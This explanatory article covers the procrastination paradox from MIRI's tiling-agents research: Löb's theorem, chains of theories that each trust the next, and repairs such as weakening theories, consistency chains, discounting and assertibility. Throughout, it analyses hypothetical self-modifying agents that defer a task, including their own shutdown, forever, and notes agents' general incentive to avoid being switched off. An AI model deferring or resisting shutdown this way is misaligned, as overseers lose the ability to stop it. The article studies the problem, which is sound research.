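# The procrastination paradox and agents that leave shutdown to their future selves

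## What are these agents, and why do they need to trust their successors?

The procrastination paradox is a result in the mathematical study of self-modifying agents, which are programs that can rewrite their own code or build other programs to act in their place. In the paradox, every agent in an endless chain proves that a later one will carry out some task, so none of them does. The result matters for AI safety because an agent might leave its own shutdown to a later version of itself.

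The research behind the procrastination paradox began with a more general worry about programs that can improve themselves. Such a program may produce a version that can improve itself too, and so on without end. A designer who has checked only the first program would like to know that its good properties last through the whole series. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff took up this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. They used the term "tiling agent" for an agent that, by its own way of deciding, approves building successors that decide in much the same way. The name comes from the way one tile repeats across a floor.

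A successor is whatever agent acts at the next step. It may be a rewritten version, a newly built machine, or the same program left alone. The unchanged program counts as a successor because an agent can be thought of as a series of separate decisions. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls the agent at the time of a single decision an "agent-moment", and defines one agent-moment as trusting another when it has the opportunity to modify the other and does not prefer to. A program that leaves its code unchanged overnight has trusted tomorrow's agent-moment, just as it would have trusted a new machine by building one.

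### An agent that acts only on proof

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff made the question of trust precise by giving their agent a very strict rule. The agent has a goal, G, and a theory, which is a formal system of axioms and rules in which it proves statements before it acts. It takes an action only if it has found a proof, in that theory, that the action leads to the goal. Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a MIRI workshop of December 2013, puts the rule in one line. For every action a that the agent takes, its theory T proves

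a → G

where the letter a stands for the statement "the agent takes action a". The smallest example has two actions, 0 and 1, and a goal that comes about if and only if the agent picks 1. The agent searches for proofs, finds one of "if I pick 1, then G", and picks 1. Since the agent is a program, "the agent takes action a" is really a statement about what that program outputs, so the program has to refer to its own source code. Programmers have a standard trick for this, known as quining.

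The agent only needs to prove that an action reaches its goal. It does not have to find the best action or work out what would have happened had it acted otherwise. Fallenstein explains that this helps because, in logic, "if P then Q" counts as true whenever P is false. An agent choosing between a $5 note and a $10 note might prove "if I take the 10, I get 1", take the 5 because of that proof, and so make the statement true by never taking the 10. Vladimir Slepnev constructed an agent that does exactly this while using a theory with no false theorems. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent avoids this problem because the only implication it needs is about the action it actually takes. The drawback is that it settles for any action that provably reaches the goal, so it has no reason to prefer reaching the goal sooner unless the goal itself mentions a date.

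Now suppose the goal takes two steps to reach. To prove that its first action leads to the goal, the agent must also prove something about what its successor will do at the second step. The successor may be a new machine that the agent builds, or the agent itself at a later time if it carries on unchanged. In both cases the agent needs a guarantee about what the successor will do before the successor has decided.

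### Provable, consistent, sound

What the agent can guarantee depends on its theory. A statement is provable in a theory if it can be derived from the axioms in a finite number of steps that follow the theory's rules. A computer can check whether each step is valid. The standard example of a theory is Peano arithmetic, which describes the whole numbers and has axioms for addition, multiplication, and mathematical induction. Because statements and proofs are strings of symbols, they can be coded as numbers, which lets Peano arithmetic express claims about proofs, including proofs in Peano arithmetic itself.

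A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* notes, so an agent that acts on proofs in such a theory could justify any action. Soundness is a stronger property than consistency, and a theory has it if all its theorems about the natural numbers are true.

A theory can be consistent but unsound. Suppose we add the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic. Assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, this axiom is false, so the new theory is unsound. But the new theory is still consistent. If the added axiom led to a contradiction, Peano arithmetic could prove its own consistency, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can do that.

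The falsehood leads to a wrong prediction about a program that goes through the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and halts when it finds one that codes a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic. The enlarged theory proves that the program will halt, but it actually runs for ever. For any particular number, the theory also proves by calculation that the program does not halt there. Logicians call such a theory omega-inconsistent, meaning that it proves that some number has a property and also disproves the property for each number. An agent that used this theory, and whose goal was that the search should end, would immediately find a proof that it will end, start the search and wait. The agent would never derive a contradiction that revealed the mistake.

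### Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

An agent would therefore like to know that its theory is sound. Write Prov(A) for the arithmetical statement "A is provable in T". Soundness then amounts to the principle

Prov(A) → A

for every statement A: if T proves it, it is so. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, shows how little of this principle T can prove about itself. A consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves "if A is provable here, then A" only when it already proves A. For statements the theory has not settled, where the assurance would be worth having, it is missing.

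The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves Prov(A) → A. Add "not A" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that A has no proof in T. But T has no proof of A exactly when T together with "not A" is consistent, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it is therefore inconsistent. Since adding "not A" to T produces a contradiction, T proves A.

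The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes a question the logician Leon Henkin posed in 1952 about what follows for a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability. Löb's theorem implies that H is provable, because the theorem requires only "if H is provable, then H", which H satisfies by construction. The procrastination paradox involves the same kind of self-reference, in which the expectation of a proof is enough to produce the proof.

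The trouble arises as soon as the agent, which we will call the parent, considers a successor with the same theory and the same rule for acting.

1. The parent may build the successor only if it has a proof in T that doing so leads to G.
2. By reading the successor's code, the parent can prove that the successor takes an action b only after finding a proof in T of b → G.
3. The parent needs b → G itself, for every action b the successor might take. The missing link is "if T proves b → G, then b → G", or in plain words, whatever my successor proves is true.
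4. By Löb's theorem, T supplies this link only for actions where it already proves b → G outright.

So the parent can approve the successor only by first vetting every action open to it. In the two-action example, action 0 does not achieve the goal, so "if the successor picks 0, then G" can hold only if the successor does not pick 0, and the parent must prove that it won't. In a toy case the parent could run the successor's code and watch. But a successor worth building can usually find things its parent cannot, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean principle requires that a parent be able to trust a successor whose choices it cannot predict. A proof-based agent cannot approve a successor that reasons in the same theory, a problem called the Löbian obstacle. It can approve a successor with a suitably weaker theory, but then each generation reasons less powerfully than the one before.

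Two examples in Weaver (2013), *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, suggest that an agent can face the same difficulty without handing control to another agent. In the first, a machine may perform some action once it has verified a sentence A. It builds an assistant to search for proofs in the machine's own theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine now knows that A is provable, but not that A is true. The best it can do is fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows that the check will succeed. In the second example, there is no assistant. The machine has a short proof that a proof of A exists, but it still cannot act, because the proof of A is too long for it ever to write out. Weaver writes that such a machine "cannot even trust itself".

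An obvious repair is to leave the theory unchanged and let the machine act when it has proved either A or that A is provable. Weaver grants that this handles both examples, but it fails when the condition for acting covers infinitely many cases. A machine can prove that, for each number n, the statement "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in my theory" is provable. It cannot conclude that no number codes such a proof, because it would then have proved its own consistency. An agent whose goal is for something to hold at every future step needs conclusions of this kind. Weaver's remedy is to add a notion weaker than truth, "assertibility", which roughly means having a perfect rational warrant. The enlarged theory proves that all its theorems are assertible but has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible".

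The obstacle extends beyond agents that search for formal proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds it in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers use to model agents. These logics typically assume that an agent knows whatever it can derive, knows the consequences of what it knows, and, when it knows something, knows that it knows it. If the agent can also form sentences that refer to themselves, these assumptions yield Löb's theorem. The usual logics also include principles such as "what I know is true", which then make them inconsistent.

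Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and two colleagues build on this with results about agents that maximise expected utility, meaning the average value of the outcomes weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. Under certain conditions, such agents do not strictly prefer to modify themselves. They describe these early results as mathematical sketches, and one of the theorems assumes that the agent's separate decisions already fit together well, which is a good part of what one would want to prove. Still, the Löbian obstacle is a limit on agents that demand certainty about reasoning as strong as their own, and these results make it hard to treat it as a law about every possible agent.

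### The shutdown problem

Research on shutdown starts from the worry that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it will usually achieve less of the goal afterwards. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that stops when an authorized person asks it to, for example by pressing a button, and that neither prevents the request nor causes it. The agent must also build only successors that behave in the same way, or it could obey every request while a copy carried on with the work. *New paper*, MIRI's post announcing its paper for a 2015 workshop on AI and ethics, lists these demands and adds that no proposal had yet met them all. The paper uses the wider term corrigibility for an agent's cooperation with correction in general, including shutdown and changes to its goals. An agent is shutdownable if it meets the narrower demand of stopping when asked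 and not trying to prevent the request.

The two lines of research meet in the demand about successors. To satisfy it, an agent has to be confident that later versions will stop when they should, and the work on tiling agents is an attempt to make such confidence possible. But confidence that a later version will stop can also be a reason to continue now. The later version may have the same reason to continue, so trust in successors might lead to never stopping.

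## How can an agent that trusts its successors put a task off forever?

An agent will put a task off forever if, at every step, it can prove that a later agent will do the task. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, illustrate this with an agent whose only goal is to press a button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. Pressing the button could stand for any one-off task, including the agent's own shutdown.

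The agent considers doing nothing, and reasons as follows.

1. Suppose I do nothing now. At the next step I will either press the button or do nothing again.
2. If I press the button at the next step, I reach my goal.
3. If I do nothing at the next step, I will have found an argument that I will still press the button at some later time, because I never do nothing without such an argument.
4. My future reasoning is sound, so that argument will be correct, and I will press the button at that later time.
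5. I reach my goal in both cases, so I may do nothing now.

The agent can establish most of this by reading its own code. Line 3, for example, requires only that the agent never do nothing unless it has an argument for doing so, and the code shows this. For line 4, the agent must also trust its successor, because it has to accept the argument it will find at the next step before seeing it.

The agent therefore does nothing. One step later it has the same code and the same choice. None of the five lines mentions the past, so the agent would find them just as convincing even if it remembered doing nothing a thousand times. At every step it is certain that it will press the button, but it never does. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, after people who always plan to do their work later.

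They also turn the story into a calculation. The agent's default action is to press the button, which is worth 1. It departs from the default only if it has a proof that the alternative is worth at least as much. Doing nothing is worth whatever the agent's choice at the next step is worth. If the agent's theory includes the principle that whatever the theory proves is true, the agent can prove that its next choice will be worth at least as much as the default, so it does nothing.

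A theory that proves its own soundness is inconsistent, so it proves everything, including that doing nothing is fine. Perhaps the agent in this version procrastinates only because its theory is inconsistent. To rule this out, we need to consider agents with consistent theories.

### The argument as a proof

Give each agent a theory of its own. Agent n acts at step n and uses the theory T(n), which contains Peano arithmetic. Each T(n) also proves that the next theory, T(n+1), is sound. That is, T(n) proves

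Prov(n+1, A) → A

for every statement A, where Prov(n+1, A) stands for "A is provable in T(n+1)". Löb's theorem does not forbid this, because it limits what a theory can prove about its own soundness, and here each theory proves the soundness of a different one.

Fallenstein (2013), in *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, imagines agents with theories like these. Each agent waits if it can prove that a later agent will press the button, and otherwise presses the button itself. Let P(n) be the statement "agent n presses the button", and let L(n) be the statement "some agent later than n presses the button". The rule for acting is then

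P(n) ↔ not Prov(n, L(n))

Agent n can read the code of agent n+1, so T(n) can prove that the next agent follows this rule. The proof of L(n) in T(n) goes like this.

1. Agent n+1 either presses the button or waits.
2. If it presses, then L(n) is true, because agent n+1 comes later than agent n.
3. If it waits, then T(n+1) proves L(n+1), because otherwise the rule would have made agent n+1 press.
4. T(n+1) is sound, so in that case L(n+1) is true, and some agent later than n+1 presses. That agent is also later than n, so L(n) is true.
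5. L(n) is true in both cases.

Since T(n) proves L(n), the rule makes agent n wait. The same proof works for every n, so every agent waits and nobody presses the button.

Agent n approved agent n+1 without having to predict how it would reason. Agent n needed to know only the rule that agent n+1 follows and the theory that agent n+1 uses. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean principle calls for this kind of approval. The chain gives the designers of tiling agents what they wanted, but its agents never press the button.

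The rule describes an idealised agent, since no program can finish searching every possible proof. A real program would search for a fixed time and press the button if it had found no proof by then. It would still put off pressing the button forever if the time limit were long enough to find a proof as short as this one.

### Consistent but unsound

Each T(n) proves L(n), and L(n) is false, so every theory in the chain is unsound, but this does not make the theories inconsistent. The proof of L(1) in T(1) is a finite string, so T(0) can verify it by calculation and conclude that agent 1 waits. It can do the same for any later agent. So T(0) proves that some later agent presses the button, but for each particular later agent, it also proves that this agent does not. This makes T(0) omega-inconsistent, like the theory that wrongly predicted the end of a search for a proof of 0 = 1. To get a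 contradiction, T(0) would have to combine infinitely many of these results, but a proof has only finitely many steps.

T(0) would be inconsistent if it could prove the general statement that every later agent waits, since this contradicts L(0). The simplest chain fails in this way. In that chain, each T(n) is just Peano arithmetic plus the principle that whatever T(n+1) proves is true. Peano arithmetic can prove that every theory in the chain contains this principle, that every T(n) therefore proves L(n), and that every agent therefore waits. T(0) contains Peano arithmetic, so it proves both that every later agent waits and that one of them presses.

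Stiennon (2013), in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, reaches the same result in another way, using a theorem of Will Sawin and Fallenstein. The definition of the simple chain is circular, because it defines each theory in terms of the next and never reaches one that is defined independently. The theorem shows that a definition of this kind has only one solution. A chain in which every theory is inconsistent satisfies the definition, since an inconsistent theory proves every statement, so that chain is the only solution.

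Herreshoff found a chain that avoids the contradiction by making the trust conditional. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) uses a suitable condition for a closely related chain, namely that the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T(n) is then Peano arithmetic plus the principle that if n meets this condition, whatever T(n+1) proves is true. For any particular n, T(n) can prove by calculation that n meets the condition, so it proves that T(n+1) is sound. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the condition holds for all n at once, because that would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent. This blocks the proof that every agent waits, and if ZFC is consistent, all the theories in the chain are consistent too.

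These theories are still unsound, and we can work out one of the false statements they prove. An agent in this chain presses the button only if its theory fails to prove the next one sound, which happens only if the agent's own number codes a contradiction in ZFC. T(0) proves this, and it also proves that some later agent presses the button. T(0) therefore proves that ZFC is inconsistent. Agent 0 in effect expects a later agent to press the button because that agent's number codes a contradiction in ZFC, but if ZFC is consistent, there is no such number and no agent ever presses the button.

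### The Procrastination Theorem

*The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) presents the general result, which it calls the Procrastination Theorem and credits to Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If every theory in an infinite sequence contains Peano arithmetic and proves that the next theory is sound, then every theory in the sequence has only nonstandard models.

A model of a theory is a collection of objects in which all the theory's axioms are true. Peano arithmetic is meant to describe the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, which form its standard model. But its axioms also hold in other collections, called nonstandard models, which contain the ordinary numbers and, after all of them, extra objects that behave like numbers. You can add 1 to an extra object or subtract 1 from it, but you never reach an ordinary number by repeatedly subtracting 1. Every consistent theory that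 extends Peano arithmetic in this way has nonstandard models, even if all its theorems are true, so having them is not a defect. The problem with the theories in the Procrastination Theorem is that they have only nonstandard models.

In any model of T(0), some later agent presses the button. T(0) proves that every agent with an ordinary number waits, so the number of the agent that presses must be one of the extra objects, which the steps 0, 1, 2 and so on never reach.

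Yudkowsky's note is one of seven brief reports that MIRI announced on 31 December 2013 in *7 new technical reports and a new paper*. Fallenstein describes the reports as written up in "quick and somewhat dirty form". But logicians who study the strength of mathematical theories have proved very similar theorems, so the result does not depend on a workshop note alone.

*On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) contains one such theorem about Σ2 statements, which claim that there is some number x such that every number y passes a test that a computer can run. "Some later agent presses the button" has this form, because it claims that there is some later agent m such that every number fails to code a proof of L(m) in T(m). A theory is Σ2-sound if every Σ2 statement it proves is true. The theorem is that no program can list an endless sequence of Σ2-sound theories in which each proves that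 the next is Σ2-sound. So the agents in the button story can go wrong even if they trust each other only about Σ2 statements.

Weaker trust can be safe. The paper also reports that an endless sequence of theories does exist when the trust covers only Σ1 statements, which claim only that some number passes a test. Every Σ1 statement that a theory in the sequence proves is true, and each theory proves that this holds for the next one.

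*Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018) contains a related theorem about a class of statements with one more layer of "every" and "some". It assumes only that the first theory, T(0), is sound for that class. If T(0) is sound and proves that T(1) is sound, then T(1) is sound, and the same reasoning applies to every later theory. In the discussion under his workshop post, Fallenstein points out that each theory in the chain proves everything the next one proves. A false theorem anywhere in the chain is therefore also a theorem of every earlier theory, back to T(0).

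### What the argument needs

The paradox arises only if the chain of agents is endless. Suppose it stops at agent 100. The statement "Some agent later than 100 presses the button" is then false, and a consistent theory will not prove it, so agent 100 presses. Agents 0 to 99 still wait, by the same reasoning as in the endless chain, but they are now right to, because the button does get pressed. The task is done at the last possible moment, which may be inconvenient.

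No real machine runs forever, but a finite lifetime helps only if the agent's theory takes account of it. The agent decides based on what its theory proves about the future, regardless of how long it will actually run. If the theory describes an endless series of steps, the agent waits at each one. If the machine then breaks down at step 1,000, it will have waited a thousand times without pressing the button.

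The sequence of theories also has to be definable in arithmetic. L(n) is about what all the later theories prove, so the theories can state it only if they have a formula that picks out T(m) for each number m. A commenter on *Results from MIRI's December workshop* pointed out that the proof of the Procrastination Theorem relied on this assumption without listing it, and a reply agreed. The commenter added that an AI would have to meet the condition anyway. This seems right, since a program can hardly build a series of successors if nothing in its code determines which theories they will use.

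More recent work in logic examines the role of the definition. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025) explains that any formal statement that a theory is sound has to refer to the theory through a particular description of it. The paper also allows for sequences with definitions too complex for a program to list their members. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* raises the question of whether the chain of Σ2-sound theories becomes possible if a program can only approximate it, by guessing each theory and revising the guess finitely many times. The paper reports that no such sequence, definable or not, exists for a much stronger kind of soundness, which covers statements about all sets of whole numbers.

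Finally, the agent must lose nothing by delaying. In Fallenstein and Soares's calculation, pressing the button is worth 1 whenever it happens. If each step of delay halved that value, pressing now would be worth 1 and pressing later at most ½, so an agent with a sound theory could not prove that waiting is as good, however much it trusted its successors. Making later presses worth less is one of several remedies, each with drawbacks.

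### Where the reasoning goes wrong

The agent's mistake is easiest to see by asking what would make L(n) true. Some agent later than n presses the button if and only if either agent n+1 presses or some agent later than n+1 does:

L(n) ↔ P(n+1) or L(n+1)

Now suppose that nobody presses. P(n+1) is false for every n, and what remains is

L(n) ↔ L(n+1)

This holds whether L(n) is false for every n or true for every n, so the links between one agent and the next don't determine which is the case. L(n) is in fact false for every n, because only an agent that presses the button could make any of these statements true, and none does.

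The agents' induction has no base case. An ordinary proof by induction shows that a claim holds for 0, and that if it holds for n, it also holds for n+1. The claim for 5 then follows from the claims for 4, 3, 2, 1 and finally 0, which is proved separately. Agent 5 instead relies on agent 6, who relies on agent 7, and so on, without ever reaching an agent who has independent grounds for expecting a press. Mathematicians call a relation well-founded if it rules out endless chains like this one. "Is smaller than" is well-founded on the whole numbers because you can only go down so many times before you reach 0, but "comes after" isn't, because there is always a later number.

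Fallenstein and Soares's calculation has the same gap. They set the value of doing nothing equal to the value of the agent's next choice. If the next choice is also to do nothing, the equation only sets the value of doing nothing equal to itself. Any value satisfies this, including 1, and the agent concludes that the value is at least 1 because it trusts itself.

In the informal story, the agents' step from "my successor will have a proof" to "a later agent will press" can fairly be called a fallacy. In the formal version the step is valid, because T(n) proves that T(n+1) is sound, but the agents are relying on a false assumption. T(n+1) proves L(n+1), which is false, so T(n+1) is not sound. Every theory in the chain proves the same falsehood about the next.

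The agents cannot discover the mistake by checking each other's proofs, because the proofs contain no errors. Experience does not help either. Agent 1,000 may know that all the agents before it waited, but their theories had already implied that each of them would. The only false prediction is that somebody will press the button at some unspecified later step, and no finite record of waiting can refute that.

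### Unsound theories and procrastinating agents

The Procrastination Theorem is a result about theories that prove one another's soundness. It does not show that agents generally tend to delay, or even that an agent with one of these theories must delay. The rule in the formal argument favours waiting, because it makes an agent wait whenever the agent can prove that a later one will press the button. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's tiling agents will take any action that provably reaches the goal, and both pressing and waiting qualify. If such an agent considered pressing first, it would find a one-line proof that pressing works and press at once. Its theory would still be unsound, since the theorem does not depend on what any actual agent does, but the unsoundness would do no harm in this case.

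An agent whose theory does not let it trust its successor also presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent that uses ZFC at every step. The Löbian obstacle stops this agent from approving even a harmless change to its own code. It also blocks the argument for waiting, so the agent takes its default action, which is to press the button. Fallenstein and Soares suggest seeing the obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox".

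Fallenstein and Soares expect the problem to reach beyond agents that use formal proofs, because the informal story requires only enough trust in a successor's reasoning. Their evidence is a system that Paul Christiano and colleagues designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle by using probabilities instead of proofs. That system is open to the paradox in almost the same form. One more system is weak evidence about reasoning agents in general, but it makes it unlikely that the paradox is just a quirk of formal proof.

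## Which ways of building the agent avoid the failure, and at what cost?

An agent with a sound theory will not put off pressing the button forever. Suppose the agent waits only if it has proved that a later agent will press the button, and otherwise presses it itself. If it waits, a later agent does press the button, because a sound theory proves only true statements.

The paradox is easy to avoid if we only care about getting the button pressed. It is harder to avoid while leaving the agents enough trust in one another to approve successors. The Procrastination Theorem in Yudkowsky's note rules out an endless chain of sound theories in which each proves that the next is fully sound. Researchers have responded by making the chain finite, limiting what the agents trust each other about, changing the goal, and loosening the rule for when an agent may act. They have also tried replacing proofs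 with probabilities, but this helps less than one might hope.

### Keeping one standard theory

Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent with two parts. One part, the suggester, proposes actions and supplies proofs that they are worth taking. The other part checks each proof, and if the proof fails, the agent takes a default action that its designers chose. The designers don't need to trust the suggester, because a bad suggestion will not come with a valid proof.

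With ZFC as its theory, this agent presses the button at the first step, because the Löbian obstacle blocks the argument for waiting. But the obstacle also makes the agent reject harmless improvements, such as a faster version of its code with the same theory and default.

Giving an agent a strict safety requirement can make things worse. *Vingean Reflection*, a summary of open problems from a MIRI workshop, points out that most logical agents of this kind want to destroy themselves because they cannot prove that they will be safe in the future. The post calls this the AI suicide problem.

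The choice of default also matters. Fallenstein and Soares compare their agent with the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than carrying on. A Gödel machine's default is to remain a Gödel machine, so it must compare every rewrite with its own future behaviour. But it can't rule out that its theory is inconsistent, and an inconsistent machine could prove anything, so it might by luck choose the best possible action. The machine therefore can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on. Pressing a button is a more useful default because the agent can easily prove its value.

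### Theories that get weaker at each step

An agent can trust a successor whose theory is weaker than its own. Fallenstein and Soares use a sequence of theories from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in which T(0) is ZFC and T(n+1) is T(n) plus the principle that whatever T(n) proves is true. An agent that uses T(7) can approve a successor that uses T(6), which can approve one that uses T(5), and so on.

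These theories are all consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a kind of infinity so large that ZFC cannot prove it exists. Fallenstein and Soares note that this is also the usual assumption for showing that ZFC is consistent.

If the T(7) agent would still be using T(7) after waiting a step, it can't approve waiting, so it presses the button at once. If waiting means handing over to a T(6) agent, it can prove that its successor will do at least as well as pressing now, so it may wait. The T(6) agent may then do the same. After seven handovers, the agent in charge uses ZFC and has no weaker theory on the list to hand over to, so it presses. The earlier agents were right to rely on a later press because the chain is finite.

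The drawback is that the agent can change itself only seven times. Starting with T(1000) would allow a thousand changes, but the designer would still have to pick a number in advance, and even a trivial change would use up a level. An unchanged agent also counts as a successor, so an agent that had to justify carrying on would use up a level at every step. Fallenstein and Soares do not find this solution particularly satisfactory.

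### An endless chain of consistency proofs

Fallenstein and Christiano found a way to keep the chain endless and the theories sound by having each theory prove less about the next. The construction in Fallenstein's note keeps the condition from Herreshoff's chain but replaces "sound" with "consistent". T(n) is Peano arithmetic plus one axiom:

if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then T(n+1) is consistent

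As in Herreshoff's chain, each theory can check the condition for its own number, so T(n) proves that T(n+1) is consistent.

The proof that T(0) is consistent takes an unusual route, because it begins by supposing that ZFC is not.

1. Work inside ZFC, and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Then some number codes a proof of a contradiction. Let n be the smallest such number.
2. The condition fails for n, so the extra axiom of T(n) adds nothing. T(n) proves exactly what Peano arithmetic proves.
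3. The condition holds for every smaller number. T(n−1) therefore amounts to Peano arithmetic plus "Peano arithmetic is consistent", T(n−2) amounts to Peano arithmetic plus the consistency of that theory, and so on down to T(0). ZFC can prove that all these theories are consistent.
4. ZFC therefore proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T(0) is consistent. Turned round, this says that if T(0) is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.
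5. Now step outside ZFC, and suppose that T(0) really is inconsistent. ZFC could verify this by calculation, and would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC would be inconsistent.

So if ZFC is consistent, T(0) is too, and so is every later theory in the chain. If T(n+1) were inconsistent, T(n) could prove this by calculation, but T(n) also proves that T(n+1) is consistent. T(n) would then be inconsistent, and by the same argument so would every earlier theory, back to T(0). Each T(n) is also sound, because it adds to Peano arithmetic only the claim that T(n+1) is consistent, which is true.

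### "Never" and "eventually"

Knowing that a successor's theory is consistent is enough for some goals but not for others. Suppose the goal is that the world is never destroyed, and a program can check whether the world is still there at any given step. Agent n+1 has proved in T(n+1) that its plan never destroys the world. If this were false, the world would be destroyed at some particular step, say step 5,000. Running the calculation up to that step would give a proof in T(n+1) that the world is destroyed, so T(n+1) would contradict itself. Agent n knows that T(n+1) is consistent, so it can conclude that the world is never destroyed without seeing agent n+1's proof.

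Now suppose the goal is that somebody eventually presses the button. Consistency alone doesn't prevent agent n+1 from proving this when nobody ever presses, because a consistent theory can be omega-inconsistent and prove that somebody presses while disproving a press at each particular step. So agent n can't rely on agent n+1's proof to justify waiting, and it takes its default action, which is to press.

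Fallenstein and Christiano's chain can support a goal like "do not destroy the world", because a false claim that something will never happen has a counterexample that turns up after a finite time. But the chain gives an agent no way to delegate a task like "cure this disease at some point", because a false claim that something will eventually happen can go unrefuted forever.

The contrast has an exception. "Somebody presses at some step" is a Σ1 statement if a program can check each step. Agents in the endless sequence that exists for trust in Σ1 statements could then rely on a successor's proof of it, and they would be right to, because their theories prove no false Σ1 statements.

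Fallenstein and Christiano's agents lose very little reasoning power. Each theory in the chain proves everything the next one proves, and also that the next one is consistent. Logicians commonly measure a theory's strength by assigning it an ordinal, a kind of number that extends counting into the infinite. A sequence of ordinals cannot keep decreasing forever, so from some point on, all the theories in the chain have the same strength by this measure. Fallenstein conjectured that they have the same strength from the start, but had not had time to check.

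A less obvious drawback is that an agent in this chain never trusts an exact copy of itself, so it has to move from T(n) to T(n+1) each time it wants to justify carrying on. *Vingean Reflection* calls this design a "consistency waterfall" and agrees that it avoids both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, but considers it undesirable for an agent to want to rewrite itself every time it examines its own code. Another design, model polymorphism, also avoids both problems and can trust an exact copy, but only for future decisions. Yudkowsky objected that such an agent trusts its future versions only because they are in the future, so it still wants its successors to differ from it in the way that time will make them differ.

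Neither design lets an agent save work by imitating a copy of itself that has just made the same decision. A commenter on *Vingean Reflection* argued that this is right. Otherwise somebody could get the agent to take any action by telling it that it was about to take that action, since the agent would conclude that the action must be safe. The post now says that the copy must have made the decision on its own, or at least that the chain of copies must end with one that did. In the button story, the chain of agents never reaches one that made the decision on its own.

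### Goals that lose value with time

Discounting avoids the paradox by changing what the agent wants. Suppose that the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step from the press onwards and 0 before it, and that each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Pressing at step 0 is then worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10

Pressing is worth 9 at step 1, 8.1 at step 2, and about 3.5 at step 10, while never pressing is worth 0.

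Without discounting, the only equation for the value v of waiting forever is v = v, which any number satisfies. With discounting, the equation becomes v = 0.9v, which holds only if v = 0, so the agent can no longer assign a high value to waiting forever. Waiting once reduces the total from 10 to at most 9, so the agent presses immediately.

Discounting also makes Fallenstein and Christiano's chain more useful, because it turns a claim about the agent's whole future into a "never" claim. Suppose the agent's successor claims that its plan is worth at least 8.1 in total. That total is an infinite sum, but the rewards after any step T can add at most 10 × 0.9^(T+1). The claim is therefore equivalent to saying that the plan never reaches a step where it has earned too little to total 8.1, even with the largest possible later rewards.

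A false claim about a plan's total reward is refuted after finitely many steps. If nobody presses the button, for example, the plan has earned nothing after steps 0, 1 and 2 and can still earn at most 7.29, which refutes any claim of a higher total. An agent that knows its successor's theory is consistent can therefore trust the successor's claims about totals. Fallenstein and Soares use this argument to compare two plans, with the reward at each step between 0 and 1. They say it leads to an approval result like their earlier one for self-modification, but they leave out the details.

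Discounting makes the agent nearly indifferent to the distant future. With a discount factor of 0.9, everything that happens after step 100 is worth less than 0.0003 out of a possible 10. The agent would let the world end after step 100 in return for a gain today slightly larger than that. A factor of 0.999 only moves the problem to about step 10,000. Discounting is harmless if a task really is more valuable when done sooner. But designers who want civilisation to last as long as possible would have to give the agent a goal that differs from their own.

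### Weaver's graded assertibility

Weaver uses his notion of assertibility to change the agent's rule for acting while keeping its goal the same. □G means "G is assertible", □□G means "it is assertible that G is assertible", and so on. His rule lets an agent act on □A whenever it would have been allowed to act on A.

This lets a machine act on its assistant's report that a proof exists. It is not enough for an agent that wants to hand over control, because it must vouch in advance for every decision its successor might make. Weaver's cautious answer is to let the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

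His bolder answer uses an endless list of constants, κ1, κ2, κ3 and so on, each exactly one larger than the next:

κ1 = κ2 + 1, κ2 = κ3 + 1, κ3 = κ4 + 1, …

Agent 1 may act if it can prove that its action leads to G with κ1 boxes in front. Agent 2 needs a proof with κ2 = κ1 − 1 boxes, so agent 1 can justify switching on agent 2.

1. Agent 2 acts only if it has proved that its action leads to G with κ2 boxes.
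2. The system proves that everything it proves is assertible. So it is assertible that agent 2's action leads to G with κ2 boxes.
3. Agent 1 knows that agent 2 will take some action. It can therefore conclude that G holds with κ2 + 1 boxes.
4. κ2 + 1 is κ1, so agent 1 has the proof it needs.

Agent 2 can justify switching on agent 3 in the same way, and the chain never has to end. All the agents use the same formal system, so none is weaker at reasoning than the one before it.

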